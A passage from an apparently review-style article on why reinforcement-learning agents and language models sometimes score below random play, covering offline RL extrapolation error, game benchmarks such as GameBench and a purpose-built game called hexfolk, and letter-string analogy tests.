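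With a discount factor of 0.9, a₁ is worth 5.26 in s₀ and a₀ is worth 4.74 in s₁. Fujimoto and colleagues consider an older, kernel-based method that estimates an action's value from recorded examples of the same action. There is only one example of a₁, so the method also values a₁ at 5.26 in s₁, above the 4.74 for a₀. The agent therefore always picks a₁, earning the reward once and then staying in s₁, where it earns nothing. An agent that picked at random would keep returning to s₀ and earning more.

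In this method, the wrong estimate affects only the final choice of action, because the updates use only recorded actions. If the updates also included unrecorded actions, as Q-learning does when it takes the maximum over all actions, the target for a₁ would rise from 5.26 to 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.74, then to 6.16, and eventually to 10. The estimate for a₀ would climb to 9. A neural network can usually distinguish situations better than this, but it uses the same weights for all of them, so raising one estimate can raise others.

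An agent that could practise would try a₁ in s₁, receive no reward and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can help such an agent, because they lead it to explore actions it knows little about. An offline agent cannot correct its estimate this way, and more training on the same log only repeats the updates that caused the error.

They tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its actions are continuous, so they used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning in which a second network, the actor, learns to output the action with the highest estimated value. They trained offline DDPG agents on three kinds of log:

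- everything an earlier DDPG agent had done in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety;
- the growing record of another DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, so that both learned from identical data;
- a million steps by an already trained expert.

In all three tests, the offline agents did much worse than the agents that had produced the logs, and their value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second test is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions in the log. That agent did better in every trial. On the expert's log, the offline agent soon learned to take actions the expert had never taken, and failed to learn the task. An expert's record contains few bad actions, so it gives the network little evidence that they are bad.

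*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result for several Atari games, where the offline algorithms of the time did worse than the player that produced the log. The best of them also had stable value estimates. Neither paper's comparison shows that the agents did worse than random play.

### Negative scores in D4RL

D4RL is a collection of logs and simulated tasks for testing offline methods. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) report scores for nine offline methods on 42 tasks, averaged over three training runs. The scores are normalised so that random play is 0 and an expert or similar reference is 100. The table counts the tasks on which each method scored more than one point below random.

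| Method | Tasks more than one point below random | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| AlgaeDICE | 8 | −15.7 |
| SAC, trained offline | 5 | −40.1 |
| BRAC-v | 5 | −91.2 |
| BRAC-p | 3 | −12.3 |
| Imitation | 3 | −57.0 |
| BEAR | 2 | −20.6 |
| CQL | 1 | −2.6 |
| BCQ | 0 | −0.3 |
| AWR | 0 | −0.4 |

SAC, the standard method from the robot relay experiment, was used here without any safeguard against unrecorded actions. Its results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, fit the theory best. Trained on a log from a moderately skilled agent, it scored −4.3. Simple imitation of the same log scored 36.1, and BCQ, the remedy of Fujimoto and colleagues, scored 40.7. In raw points, SAC earned about −809, below the −280 that *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists for random play.

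SAC did much better, scoring 30.5, when it learned from a log of an untrained agent's random behaviour. Random behaviour is a poor example to follow, but the log contains a wider variety of actions, so the network has to extrapolate less. Two other simulated robots show the same pattern. Hopper scored 11.3 with the random log and 0.8 with the skilled agent's log, and Walker2d scored 4.1 and 0.9.

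Some of the negative scores have other causes. BRAC-v penalises departures from the log, yet it scored −91.2 at controlling cars on a ring road. Imitation, which uses no value estimates, scored −57.0 on the same task, although the controller it copied defines a score of 100. Imitation may have failed because its copy was imperfect and steered the traffic into situations the log does not contain. In the smallest maze, BRAC-v scored −16.0 and AlgaeDICE −15.7, while SAC without safeguards scored 88.2. At driving through a simulated town, seven of the nine methods scored below random, including imitation and CQL.

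Many of the other negative scores are too small to mean much. For the task of moving a ball with a robot hand, *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) lists −6 for random play and 4,234 for the expert. A normalised score of −0.3 on this task is therefore only about 13 points below random play, on a scale of more than 4,200. Even SAC with practice scored −0.2 there. Fu and colleagues give no measure of the spread over the three runs, so only the larger negative scores are good evidence of performance below random. A score of 0 can also mean complete failure, as in the larger mazes for a four-legged robot, where random play never reaches the goal.

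### Staying close to the log

Imitation, also known as behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the recorded action from the situation. It uses no value estimates, so it avoids extrapolation error, but it also copies the recorded player's mistakes.

BCQ is designed to keep the advantage of learning values. One network learns to propose actions similar to those in the log, another adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest value estimate. The update target also uses only actions proposed this way. BCQ amounts to imitation when there is a single proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when there are many proposals and unlimited adjustment.

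Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple version of BCQ, which uses a table instead of a network, does at least as well as the recorded player from any situation in the log. The proof assumes that an action taken in a given situation always has the same result, and that the log contains every situation its steps lead to, unless the episode ends there. In their robot experiments, BCQ matched or beat the recorded player every time. Imitation did best on the expert's log. But when the log came from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, imitation did poorly and BCQ clearly outperformed that noisy expert.

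They also varied the limit on how far BCQ could adjust the proposed actions. On the expert's log, its performance dropped and its value estimates became less stable as the limit increased. This is better evidence for extrapolation error than a comparison between different algorithms, because only the distance BCQ could move from the log changed.

Staying close to the log hurts performance whenever a better action lies outside it. In the example with ten actions, an agent restricted to the recorded action is right every time only because that action happens to be the best. If the recorded action were worth 0 and an unrecorded one were worth 1, the restricted agent would never choose the better action, while a random player would choose it 10% of the time.

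Imitation also has trouble combining parts of different records. If one record leads from A to B and another from B to C, an agent could in principle travel from A to C. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) reports that agents trained to imitate paths towards a given goal struggle when no single record connects the starting point to that goal. Value learning can connect the two records because it passes the value of reaching C back through B to A.

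### Deliberate pessimism

Another family of methods lowers the value estimates of actions that the log does not support. The best known is conservative Q-learning (CQL). If the network in the ten-action example subtracted 3 from its estimate for each unrecorded action, the good action would have the highest estimate 81% of the time when the errors have a standard deviation of 2, compared with 3.6% without the penalty. The penalty makes most of the estimates too low rather than more accurate, so a large positive error is less likely to decide the choice.

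In D4RL, CQL fell noticeably below random on only one task. It was also the only one of the nine methods to score above zero in a medium-sized maze whose log consists of walks between other places, where it scored 61.2 and imitation scored 0. So a pessimistic agent can do more than copy, but a large penalty can also make it overlook an unrecorded action that is better.

*SMAC* (2026) lists the same two approaches and a third that restricts only the actions used to compute the targets. Researchers have also tried allowing a little extrapolation. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method from 2024 that mixes recorded actions with slightly different ones when it computes the targets, and another that steers the agent from unfamiliar situations back towards familiar ones.

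### Imitation on new game levels

D4RL tests agents in the environment the log came from, but *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested offline agents on new levels of Procgen, the set of 16 generated games. The researchers trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game and recorded a million steps of their play. They used this log to train an imitation agent, three agents that learn values (BCQ, CQL and IQL) and two agents based on transformers, the type of network used in language models. They then tested all six on 100 levels that were not in the log.

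Imitation did better than the other five methods on the new levels, and PPO with practice did better than imitation. Replacing half of the log with steps by a half-trained player should favour methods that can tell good actions from bad ones, but it did not change the order. On a simulated shopping website with a log of human customers, imitation again did better than BCQ and CQL on new instructions, in both average score and success rate.

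Value learning can still be useful. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with a log of mixed quality, the value-learning methods did as well as imitation or better in most games. When trained on many levels at once, they fell behind imitation, even on the training levels. With the mixed log, the average gap in performance between training and new levels was about the same for every method. Much of imitation's advantage on new levels therefore seems to come from learning the training levels better, not from handling novelty better.

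With the log fixed at a million steps, drawing it from 100,000 levels instead of 200 clearly improved every method's performance on new levels. A log ten times as large from the same 200 levels improved performance only slightly. The comparisons are with imitation and PPO and are averaged over 16 games, so they don't show whether an agent fell below random play in any one game.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) presents a method that first learns a model of the games from the log, then trains the agent inside that model on situations selected for what the agent can learn from them. The paper reports higher scores than existing offline methods on new levels of seven Procgen games, though from only three training runs. Training in a learned model can expose some of the agent's mistakes, but only where the model correctly predicts the results of actions missing from the log.

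### Obstacles beyond value learning

Agents trained with newer methods can evidently perform well without ranking all actions accurately, which suggests that overestimated values may no longer be the main problem. In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022) tested four of these methods on nine robot tasks. They compared how each agent's value network ranked a set of actions with the ranking by a nearly optimal agent that had been able to practise. The average rank correlations were between −0.06 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On the HalfCheetah log from a moderately skilled agent, the best-performing method had a correlation of 0.01, while a less successful one had 0.13. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the practised agent's ranking, which is also an estimate.

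*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) reached a stronger conclusion by studying how performance changes with the amount of data. It found that value learning often limits performance less than policy extraction (the step that turns value estimates into a rule for acting) and the policy's ability to handle unfamiliar situations during the test. Even in the environment the log came from, a policy that acts differently from the recorded player will reach different situations, where choosing a good action depends on how well the policy generalises. The paper suggests collecting logs that cover more situations and using the value network to continue training the policy during the test.

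This is compatible with the results of Fujimoto and colleagues, because their agents had no protection against overestimation, whereas the methods in use by 2024 did. Once an agent no longer selects actions because their values are greatly overestimated, other weaknesses determine how well it does.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still gives extrapolated values and the spread of their errors as the reason for keeping a policy close to the data. But it leaves the value-learning procedure unchanged and studies the step that improves the policy.

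In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the effect of pessimism on an agent's performance in new environments depends less on the amount of pessimism than on whether it is applied consistently across equivalent situations. They tested this with a simulated arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole setup leaves the task essentially unchanged, so an agent that has learned the task at four shoulder positions could in principle do it at any position. They trained networks on value estimates that were too low by up to a chosen amount, with either the same pattern of errors at all four positions or different patterns.

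When estimates were up to 1 too low, as much as the highest possible score, both kinds of network scored 1.0 on the training positions. On new positions, the network with consistent pessimism scored 0.99 and the other scored 0.68. With ten times as much pessimism, the consistent network still scored 0.99 on new positions, while the other scored 0.23 and no longer did well on the training positions.

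Real logs are rarely so even. A log may contain many examples of an action in one place and none in an equivalent place, so a pessimistic method will rate that action differently in the two places. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with logs from a single shoulder position. IQL, one of the methods that had trailed imitation on Procgen, scored 0.49 on new positions after training on an expert's log. When they also trained its policy to give the same output for rotated copies of each situation, the score rose to 0.98. With a log of poor play, it rose from 0.32 to 0.85. As with the symmetric network in Charniak's grid, the improvement depends on the researcher knowing which situations are equivalent. Weltevrede and colleagues tested it on only this task.

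## Language models playing unfamiliar strategy games

The agents in the last two sections learned a game by playing it or from records of other players. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, can attempt a game without practice. A program describes the rules and the current position in words, and the model replies with a move. However, the model's training text may already contain a lot about the game. A good result in chess, for instance, could be due largely to chess books and recorded games online. To test how language models handle unfamiliar games, researchers need games that few people have written about or that did not exist when the model's training ended.

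### GameBench and the claim about GPT-4

*GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on nine games. The researchers chose games for which they knew of no published strategy guide and no online forum about how to improve. These include *Santorini*, in which two players move pawns and build towers on a five-by-five board, *Hive*, in which each player tries to surround the other's queen bee, and *Codenames*, a word-guessing game for teams. The models played against each other, a person and a player that picked its actions at random.

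Both models were also prompted to reason aloud before choosing an action (chain-of-thought prompting). GPT-4 played a third way as well, predicting how the game might continue after each action and searching through its own predictions.

Some players met often and others never, so raw win rates could mislead. Costarelli and colleagues therefore used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player *i* a rating βᵢ such that

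P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, and it is even when the ratings are equal. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable. It can compare players that never met if they are connected through other opponents. Costarelli and colleagues gave every game the same total weight, repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the matches and averaged the ratings. The last column below gives each player's chance of beating the random player, calculated from its rating.

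| Player | Rating | Implied chance against random |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 | 91% |
| GPT-4, reasoning aloud | 0.16 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning aloud | 0.06 | 64% |
| GPT-4, searching its predictions | −0.10 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.48 | about 50% |
| Random player | −0.50 | |
| GPT-4 | −0.89 | 40% |

The claim that GPT-4 can do worse than random action is based on the bottom row. Even at face value, the deficit is moderate, since GPT-4 would win four matches out of ten. Costarelli and colleagues support the claim by noting that the upper quartile of GPT-4's resampled ratings lay below the random player's lower quartile. This is a much weaker condition than non-overlapping 95% intervals.

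The result also depends heavily on one game, and the paper is inconsistent about which. According to the text, it is *Sea Battle*, a naval game for teams of three in which GPT-4 lost all its matches. The published average scores, on which 1 is a win and 0 a loss in most of the games, point to a different game.

| Game | Random player | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reasoning aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Air, Land, Sea* | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
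| *Arctic Scavengers* | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| *Are You the Traitor?* | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| *Codenames* | 0.18 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| *Hive* | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| *Pit* | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| *Santorini* | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| *Two Rooms and a Boom* | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| *Sea Battle* | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 scored zero in *Air, Land, Sea*, a card game about controlling three areas. Across all nine games, GPT-4 averages 0.39 and the random player 0.48. Without *Air, Land, Sea*, the averages are 0.44 and 0.45, so the gap almost disappears. Leaving out *Sea Battle* instead gives 0.42 and 0.47. These averages are only a rough check, because they ignore who the opponents were. But Costarelli and colleagues concede that one bad game should not lower GPT-4's rating so much, and that leaving out *Sea Battle* changed the overall picture considerably.

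GPT-4's results varied more clearly with the type of game. It scored above the random player's average in three games that depend on word meanings or conversation (*Codenames*, *Are You the Traitor?* and *Two Rooms and a Boom*) and below it in the other six. This fits a model that learned mostly from text, but there were few matches and nobody had predicted the pattern.

The human rating is weak evidence about people in general. One of the benchmark's creators played nearly all the matches, with a friend joining for *Codenames*. The score table has entries for this person in only five of the nine games, yet the rating table has values for all nine. According to the text, the person lost only in *Codenames*, but the score table lists an average of 0.43 in *Santorini*.

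The games were also not entirely new to GPT-4, which could describe them and their rules when Costarelli and colleagues asked. They could not tell whether its training data had also included strategic advice. To test this, they proposed giving models a strategy guide and comparing how much it helped in these games and in familiar ones, but they left the experiment for future work.

GameBench is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 played worse than random in general, but it is better evidence that the prompt affected its play. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, its average score rose from 0.00 to 0.81 in *Air, Land, Sea* and from 0.20 to 0.51 in *Sea Battle*. The network was the same, so its weights already contained whatever it needed for the higher scores.

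### A game written for the experiment

For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a new game, hexfolk, in November 2026 to avoid the question of what a model had already read. Two players compete on an island of 11 by 11 hexagons. Each starts with a capital city, one warrior and five stars, the game's only currency. Cities produce stars, which players spend on units, technologies, roads, walls and harvesting resources. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Both players can see the whole board.

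Hexfolk's mechanics draw on *The Battle of Polytopia* and *Catan*. A language model cannot know hexfolk, but it could apply what it knows about other strategy games, such as the value of expanding early. Hexfolk is therefore a fair test of the kind of transfer people are supposed to be good at, although Lucca did not test any people.

Before the test games, Lucca recorded the questions and the expected answers in the project's code repository. Language models played each opponent 50 times, twice on each of 25 maps, so that each side moved first once per map. One player counted as better than another only if the 95% interval for its share of wins lay entirely above the other player's interval.

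The random player chose uniformly among all legal actions, including ending the turn. A player that followed a simple list of priorities (capture what you can, make attacks that win, keep units at cities, harvest, move towards the nearest city) beat it in 98% of 200 games.

Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, two small open models with about eight billion and three billion weights, played in two ways. In the free version, the model wrote out each action itself. About 98% of its decisions were invalid, and the program ended the turn after each invalid decision. Both models lost all 50 games against the random player.

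Many of the invalid decisions were attempts to train a new unit in a city where another unit was standing. The instructions in early trials did not include the rule against this. Lucca added it, but such attempts still made up 75% of Llama's invalid decisions and 43% of Ministral's. The models made only about 30 decisions per game, one for each round, because the first decision in a round was nearly always invalid and ended the turn. The unit in the city then could not move away, so the same attempt was probably still illegal in the next round. The agent that kept walking into a maze wall was similarly stuck repeating an action that failed.

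In the restricted version, the model saw a numbered list of legal actions and could answer only with one of the numbers. Lucca expected both models to beat random play now. Neither made an invalid move, but Llama won only 5 games, lost 37 and drew 8. Its win rate was 10%, with an interval from 4.3% to 21.4%. Ministral won 1, lost 47 and drew 2. Both results are clearly below the random player's.

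Results were more mixed for two models that Lucca ran on a local computer. Against random play, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B won 2 games, lost 30 and drew 18. The similarly sized Qwen 2.5 7B won 15, lost 20 and drew 15, so the test did not show a clear difference between it and the random player. Neither model won any of its 50 games against the list of priorities.

### Short turns

In hexfolk a player can take many actions in a turn, and a turn normally lasts until the player chooses to end it. Lucca replayed the recorded games and found that the losing models ended their turns early. The table shows the number of actions per turn, excluding the one that ends it. The figures for models that ran on remote servers are averages over games against several opponents.

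| Player | Won, lost, drawn against random | Actions per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 1, 47, 2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5, 37, 8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local | 2, 30, 18 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, local | 15, 20, 15 | 2.7 |
| gemini-decision | 40, 9, 1 | 1.8 |
| nimble-decision | 50, 0, 0 | 5.0 |

The random player took about 2.8 actions per turn. With ten legal actions, it had only a one in ten chance of ending its turn at each choice, so it usually kept going. Hexfolk rewards expansion, so a player that keeps moving its units and spending its stars makes some progress by accident. At the end of a typical turn, the random player had 6 stars left, while Llama had 20 and Ministral had 32.

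In the free version of the experiment, the players did almost nothing except end their turns, and they lost every game to random play. So passivity alone is enough to put a player far below the random baseline in hexfolk.

Short turns do not fully explain the other results. Qwen took about as many actions per turn as the random player and still did not beat it. The system gemini-decision took only 1.8 actions per turn, little more than the local Llama, but won 40 of its 50 games. Which actions a player takes evidently matters too. Attacking and training new units made up 17% of gemini-decision's actions but only 4% of the remote-server Llama's, about the same share as the random player's. Lucca presents the analysis of short turns as a hypothesis because it was not part of the original plan.

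### The order of the options

A reviewer of the paper pointed out that the order of the options was another possible explanation, because the option to end the turn was always last and language models often favour options in certain positions. Lucca therefore had the two local models play another 50 games each against the random player, with the options shuffled at every decision.

Contrary to the prediction, neither model ended its turns less often once that option was no longer last. In games against the random player, the share of actions that ended the turn hardly changed for Llama, from 38% to 40%, and rose from 27% to 47% for Qwen.

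| | Original order: won, lost, drawn | Shuffled order: won, lost, drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, local | 2, 30, 18 | 9, 20, 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, local | 15, 20, 15 | 11, 28, 11 |

In the original order, Llama was clearly worse than the random player by Lucca's criterion, while Qwen could not be separated from it. Shuffling the options reversed these results, although each model's win rates in the two orders had overlapping intervals. Together, the two models won 17 of 100 games in the original order and 20 of 100 in the shuffled order, compared with 50 and 48 for the random player. The order of the options therefore cannot explain why small models lost to random play, but 50 games per model in each order are too few to say which of these two models is below the baseline.

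Llama strongly preferred the first option, choosing it in about 66% of its decisions in the original order and 62% in the shuffled order. A uniform random choice would have picked it 27% and 22% of the time. Always taking the first option in a shuffled list is the same as playing at random. This may be why shuffling brought Llama closer to the random player, although Lucca did not test this.

### Two decision models that beat random play

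The two systems at the bottom of the table of short turns, gemini-decision and nimble-decision, are decision models. The user supplies a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In hexfolk, the program played the option with the highest probability.

Both decision models clearly beat the random player, but they differed against stronger opponents. Gemini-decision lost all 50 games to the priority-list player. Nimble-decision won 20 of 50 against it and drew 3, too close for the test to show which was stronger. Nimble-decision also won 32 of 50 games against a player that tries every legal action one step ahead and chooses the one with the best result. A search program that simulates several turns ahead, taking about 60 milliseconds per move, beat the priority-list player in 95% of games, so much stronger play was possible.

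The decision models' success shows that a trained network can do well in a game it has never seen when it only has to pick from a list of legal actions. The comparison with the small language models is flawed because the decision models played before Lucca added the rule about occupied cities to the instructions. But this difference can hardly explain why the language models did worse, since they had the more complete instructions and could not choose an illegal action anyway.

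The restricted language models could answer only with a number, so they could not write out a plan before choosing. Doing so might have changed their results, since GPT-4's results in GameBench improved a lot when it wrote out its reasoning. Lucca did not try this with the small models or search for better prompts.

The study has other limits. Lucca, an independent researcher, worked alone on a small budget and used AI assistants to write code and help draft the text. The study covers one game, and its detailed results are available only on request. Lucca removed those results from the repository's history before releasing it but kept the dates, so readers have to rely partly on Lucca's word for the order of events. The small models' low scores are still hard to dismiss, because Llama lost heavily to random play in two separate sets of 50 games on different computers, and Lucca had predicted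 otherwise.

### Scoring single decisions

Researchers can compute a nearly perfect strategy for small card and dice games and compare every decision with it. This identifies bad decisions that a win or a loss alone would not reveal. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) made this comparison in *Instrumenting Failure* for three open models with 12 to 14 billion weights. They used five games in which each player has some information hidden from the other, including two simplified kinds of poker and a version of Liar's Dice with one die per player. These games are standard in research, so the models' training data may have included text about them.

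One of their measures is regret, defined here as how much less a single action is worth than the best one available. They calculated these values assuming that the opponent plays the nearly perfect strategy. For each model, they compared its regret with that of a player choosing uniformly at random, in all 60 combinations of five games, four opponents and three amounts of memory about earlier rounds.

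| Model | Worse than random | Better than random | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 43 | 7 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 9 | 35 | 16 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20 | 22 | 18 |

The models were better than random in 100 of the 180 comparisons and worse in 39, and OLMo accounted for about half of those 39. Kingston and colleagues played so many hands that even a small difference could count as clear. Their measure, regret, compares a model's choices with the best reply to perfect play, so the best reply to a weak opponent, such as one who always bets, may count as a mistake. A model with more regret than the random player did not necessarily lose more money.

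None of the 39 failures can come from invalid moves, because the program never had to replace an action. A more likely cause is that the models' actions often didn't depend on the situation. Kingston and colleagues first ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always produces its most probable answer. They examined 46 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the model saw different situations with the same legal actions. In 16 of these, the model took the same action in every such situation. This was not a fault in 6 of the 16, because the nearly perfect strategy was also constant. In the other 10, the nearly perfect strategy varied its action.

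With a temperature of 0.2, which adds a little randomness to the answers, the number of combinations with completely constant play fell from 16 to 5. Much of the rigidity therefore came from always taking the most probable answer. Ghosh and colleagues' argument that a deterministic policy is safe only if its fixed choice is right also applies here.

Kingston and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to estimate the probability of each card or die the opponent might be hiding. On average, the estimates were further from the correct probabilities than those of a player who never updated an initial guess. OLMo's actions fitted its own stated beliefs no better than random actions would have. Qwen's and Mistral's actions fitted theirs better than chance, but far from perfectly. Some of the mismatch may come from the wording, because the question about beliefs assumed a perfect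 opponent and the question about actions did not mention one.

### How the interface changes the score

A language model's score depends on the program between the model and the game, which controls what the model sees and what happens to its answer. Good strategy will not help a model that cannot read the board properly. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six well-known video games, including *Tetris*, *Super Mario Bros.* and *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Without extra help, models that can process images failed to beat random play in 40% of their runs.

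The benchmark also includes a set of aids, which the paper calls a harness. In *Tetris*, *Sokoban* and two other games, one part of the harness replaces the picture with a table of the objects and their positions. Another part records recent moves and lessons from earlier mistakes. With these aids, 86.7% of the runs beat random play. The improvement was statistically significant in five of the six games.

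This shows that many scores near the random baseline did not reflect the limits of the models' planning. But a model that fails to beat random play has not necessarily done worse than it. In *Sokoban* and the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, more than three quarters of the models often scored zero without help, and random play may not have scored much more. The games also have no opponents, so the results do not show how well the models would have played against one.

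GameBench may show the same problem. GPT-4 had to read positions in *Hive* from pictures, while GPT-3.5, which could not process images, received descriptions written by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.80 in *Hive*, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4. The difference may be chance, since there were so few matches, but it is plausible that GPT-4 chose worse moves directly from pictures than it would have after describing them first.

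Designers also have to decide what happens when a model gives an invalid answer. In hexfolk, an invalid answer ends the turn, which is about the worst outcome for the player short of losing units. *RuleSmith* (2026) used a gentler rule in CivMini, another purpose-built game, in which an empire fights a group of nomads on a seven-by-seven board. If the model's answer for a unit is missing or illegal, the program picks the first legal action from attacking, gathering resources, moving and resting, in that order.

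CivMini also makes it harder for a model to be passive by accident. Each unit takes exactly one action per turn, and the model chooses all the actions in a single answer, so it cannot end the turn before its other units have acted. It also receives a list of legal actions and a strategy guide with suggestions for the current situation. A model that produced only unreadable text would still attack whenever it could and might well do better than a random player, whereas in hexfolk it would lose every game.

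*RuleSmith* aimed to adjust the rules until both sides won about equally often when language models controlled them, so its win rates measure balance rather than skill. But the contrast with hexfolk shows that a score below random can depend on how the program handles mistakes as well as on how many the model makes.

### Legal moves and bad strategy

Some language models beat random play comfortably in competitive games, even without much strategic skill. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBENCH*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models on ten familiar games. Four of these, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, involve neither luck nor hidden information. The researchers ran 50 matches for each pairing, with each player going first in half of them. For games with a winner and a loser, their measure is

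relative advantage = (matches won − matches lost) / matches played

Relative advantage is 1 for a player that wins every match, 0 for an even result and −1 for a player that loses every match. In the four games without luck, all the language models had a substantial advantage over the random player. Against a standard search program that simulated 1,000 continuations before each move, their relative advantage was close to −1. The random baseline in such games is so low that a player can be far above it and still lose nearly every match against a competent opponent.

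In games with more luck or hidden information, the models often did about as well as the search program, and GPT-4 beat it at a simplified form of poker. But at Liar's Dice, the models did almost as badly as in the four board games.

Duan and colleagues counted only valid matches, which reduces the effect of illegal moves on the scores. The models completed at least 90% of their matches, so this excluded relatively few. They also examined 157 turns by hand to classify the mistakes GPT-4 made when it wrote out its reasoning against the stronger opponents, using categories that could overlap. In about 45% of cases, GPT-4 made a sensible plan but chose a move that did not carry it out. In 33%, it missed an immediate win or an immediate threat. It misread the position in only about 10%.

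GPT-4's main weakness on these familiar boards was choosing moves, rather than reading the position or following the rules. It lost matches to a search program because of these mistakes, but a random player rarely takes advantage of them. Bad strategy is therefore less likely than doing nothing to make a player perform worse than random, unless the strategy is consistently wrong.

Reasoning before moving did not help every model in these games. It lowered CodeLlama-34B's average relative advantage against GPT-3.5 from −0.01 to −0.09. GPT-3.5's average rose slightly, and GPT-4's did not change. Duan and colleagues conclude that weaker models can introduce new errors when they reason. The small models in hexfolk might therefore not have improved much even if they had been able to write out a plan.

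### Whether frontier models still fall below random

The clearest cases of below-random play in competitive games come from small models. The version of GPT-4 in GameBench was among the strongest models of 2023, but its low rating depended largely on one game and disappeared when it wrote out its reasoning. The best performer in *LMGAME-BENCH* was o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, but the benchmark's games had no opponents. Lucca left out frontier models because of their cost, and states that the hexfolk results are not evidence of how the strongest models would play.

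These studies therefore don't establish whether any frontier model of late 2026 does worse than random in an unfamiliar competitive game. In hexfolk, at least, this is unlikely if the model receives the position as text, a list of legal actions and time to reason. A priority list of a few lines beats the random player in 98% of games, and a frontier model could probably write one from the rules alone. A game in which the obvious plan tends to lose would be a harder test, because a player that follows the plan consistently could lose to one that follows it only occasionally, by chance.

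## Letter puzzles given to children, adults and language models

Lucca did not test people on hexfolk, so the game is of little use for judging the claim that people handle unfamiliar situations better because they reason by analogy. Researchers have compared people and models directly on short letter-string puzzles, which are a much smaller task.

### Carrying over relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner published the best-known account of analogy, structure-mapping theory, in 1983. According to the theory, a person who draws an analogy matches the objects in a familiar situation with those in a new one, carries over the relations between them and drops the objects' own features. Someone who compares an atom with the solar system matches the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, and carries over the relation "revolves around" but not the sun's heat and colour. People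 also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially one of cause and effect. The sun's attraction makes the planets revolve, so people carry over attraction and revolution together. Using relations in this way to solve a new problem is called analogical transfer.

Letter-string puzzles, which Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s, test extrapolation with a few characters. If ab becomes ac, what does gh become? Most people answer gi, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer gc also fits, if the rule is "replace the last letter with c", but this rule carries over a specific letter instead of the relation between letters. Logic alone does not determine which answer is right, so researchers usually count the one people prefer as correct.

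The same rule works with any ordered list, including a shuffled alphabet or a row of symbols:

| Start of the list | Example | New string | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a b c d e f g h i` | `a b` becomes `a c` | `g h` | `g i` |
| `x y l k w b f z t` | `x y` becomes `x l` | `w b` | `w f` |
| `* @ % ! ^ #` | `* @` becomes `* %` | `! ^` | `! #` |

Solvers have to write the answer themselves, and two letters picked at random would match gi once in 676 attempts on average. Random guessing therefore scores so close to zero that no model can score noticeably below it. These puzzles can show whether people transfer a rule better than models do, but not whether a model does worse than random.

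### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a late-2022 version of GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy, including letter strings, on which they compared it with students in Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, replacing a letter with its successor or sorting letters into order. In the harder puzzles, the new string also had a different form. For example, if abcd becomes abce, iijjkkll should become iijjkkmm. Each difference in form counts as one generalisation, and the hardest puzzles combined three.

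GPT-3 did better than the average of the 57 students. Its odds of a right answer were 1.76 times theirs, so if the students had scored 50%, GPT-3 would have scored 64%. Most of the advantage came from puzzles that involved no generalisation. The types of puzzle that were difficult for the students tended to be difficult for GPT-3 too, with a correlation of 0.7.

GPT-3 also beat students on digit matrices, three-by-three grids in which the solver works out the missing digits. A replication by de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the direction and significance of the matrix results with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model.

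Students were clearly better than GPT-3 at comparing stories. The task was to read one story and choose which of two others was more analogous to it. Both candidates shared simple relations with the first story, but only one had the same causes and effects. When the candidates had different characters and objects from the first story, GPT-3's choices were not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Of the 54 students who took the test, 15 chose correctly every time.

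### What happened when the alphabet changed

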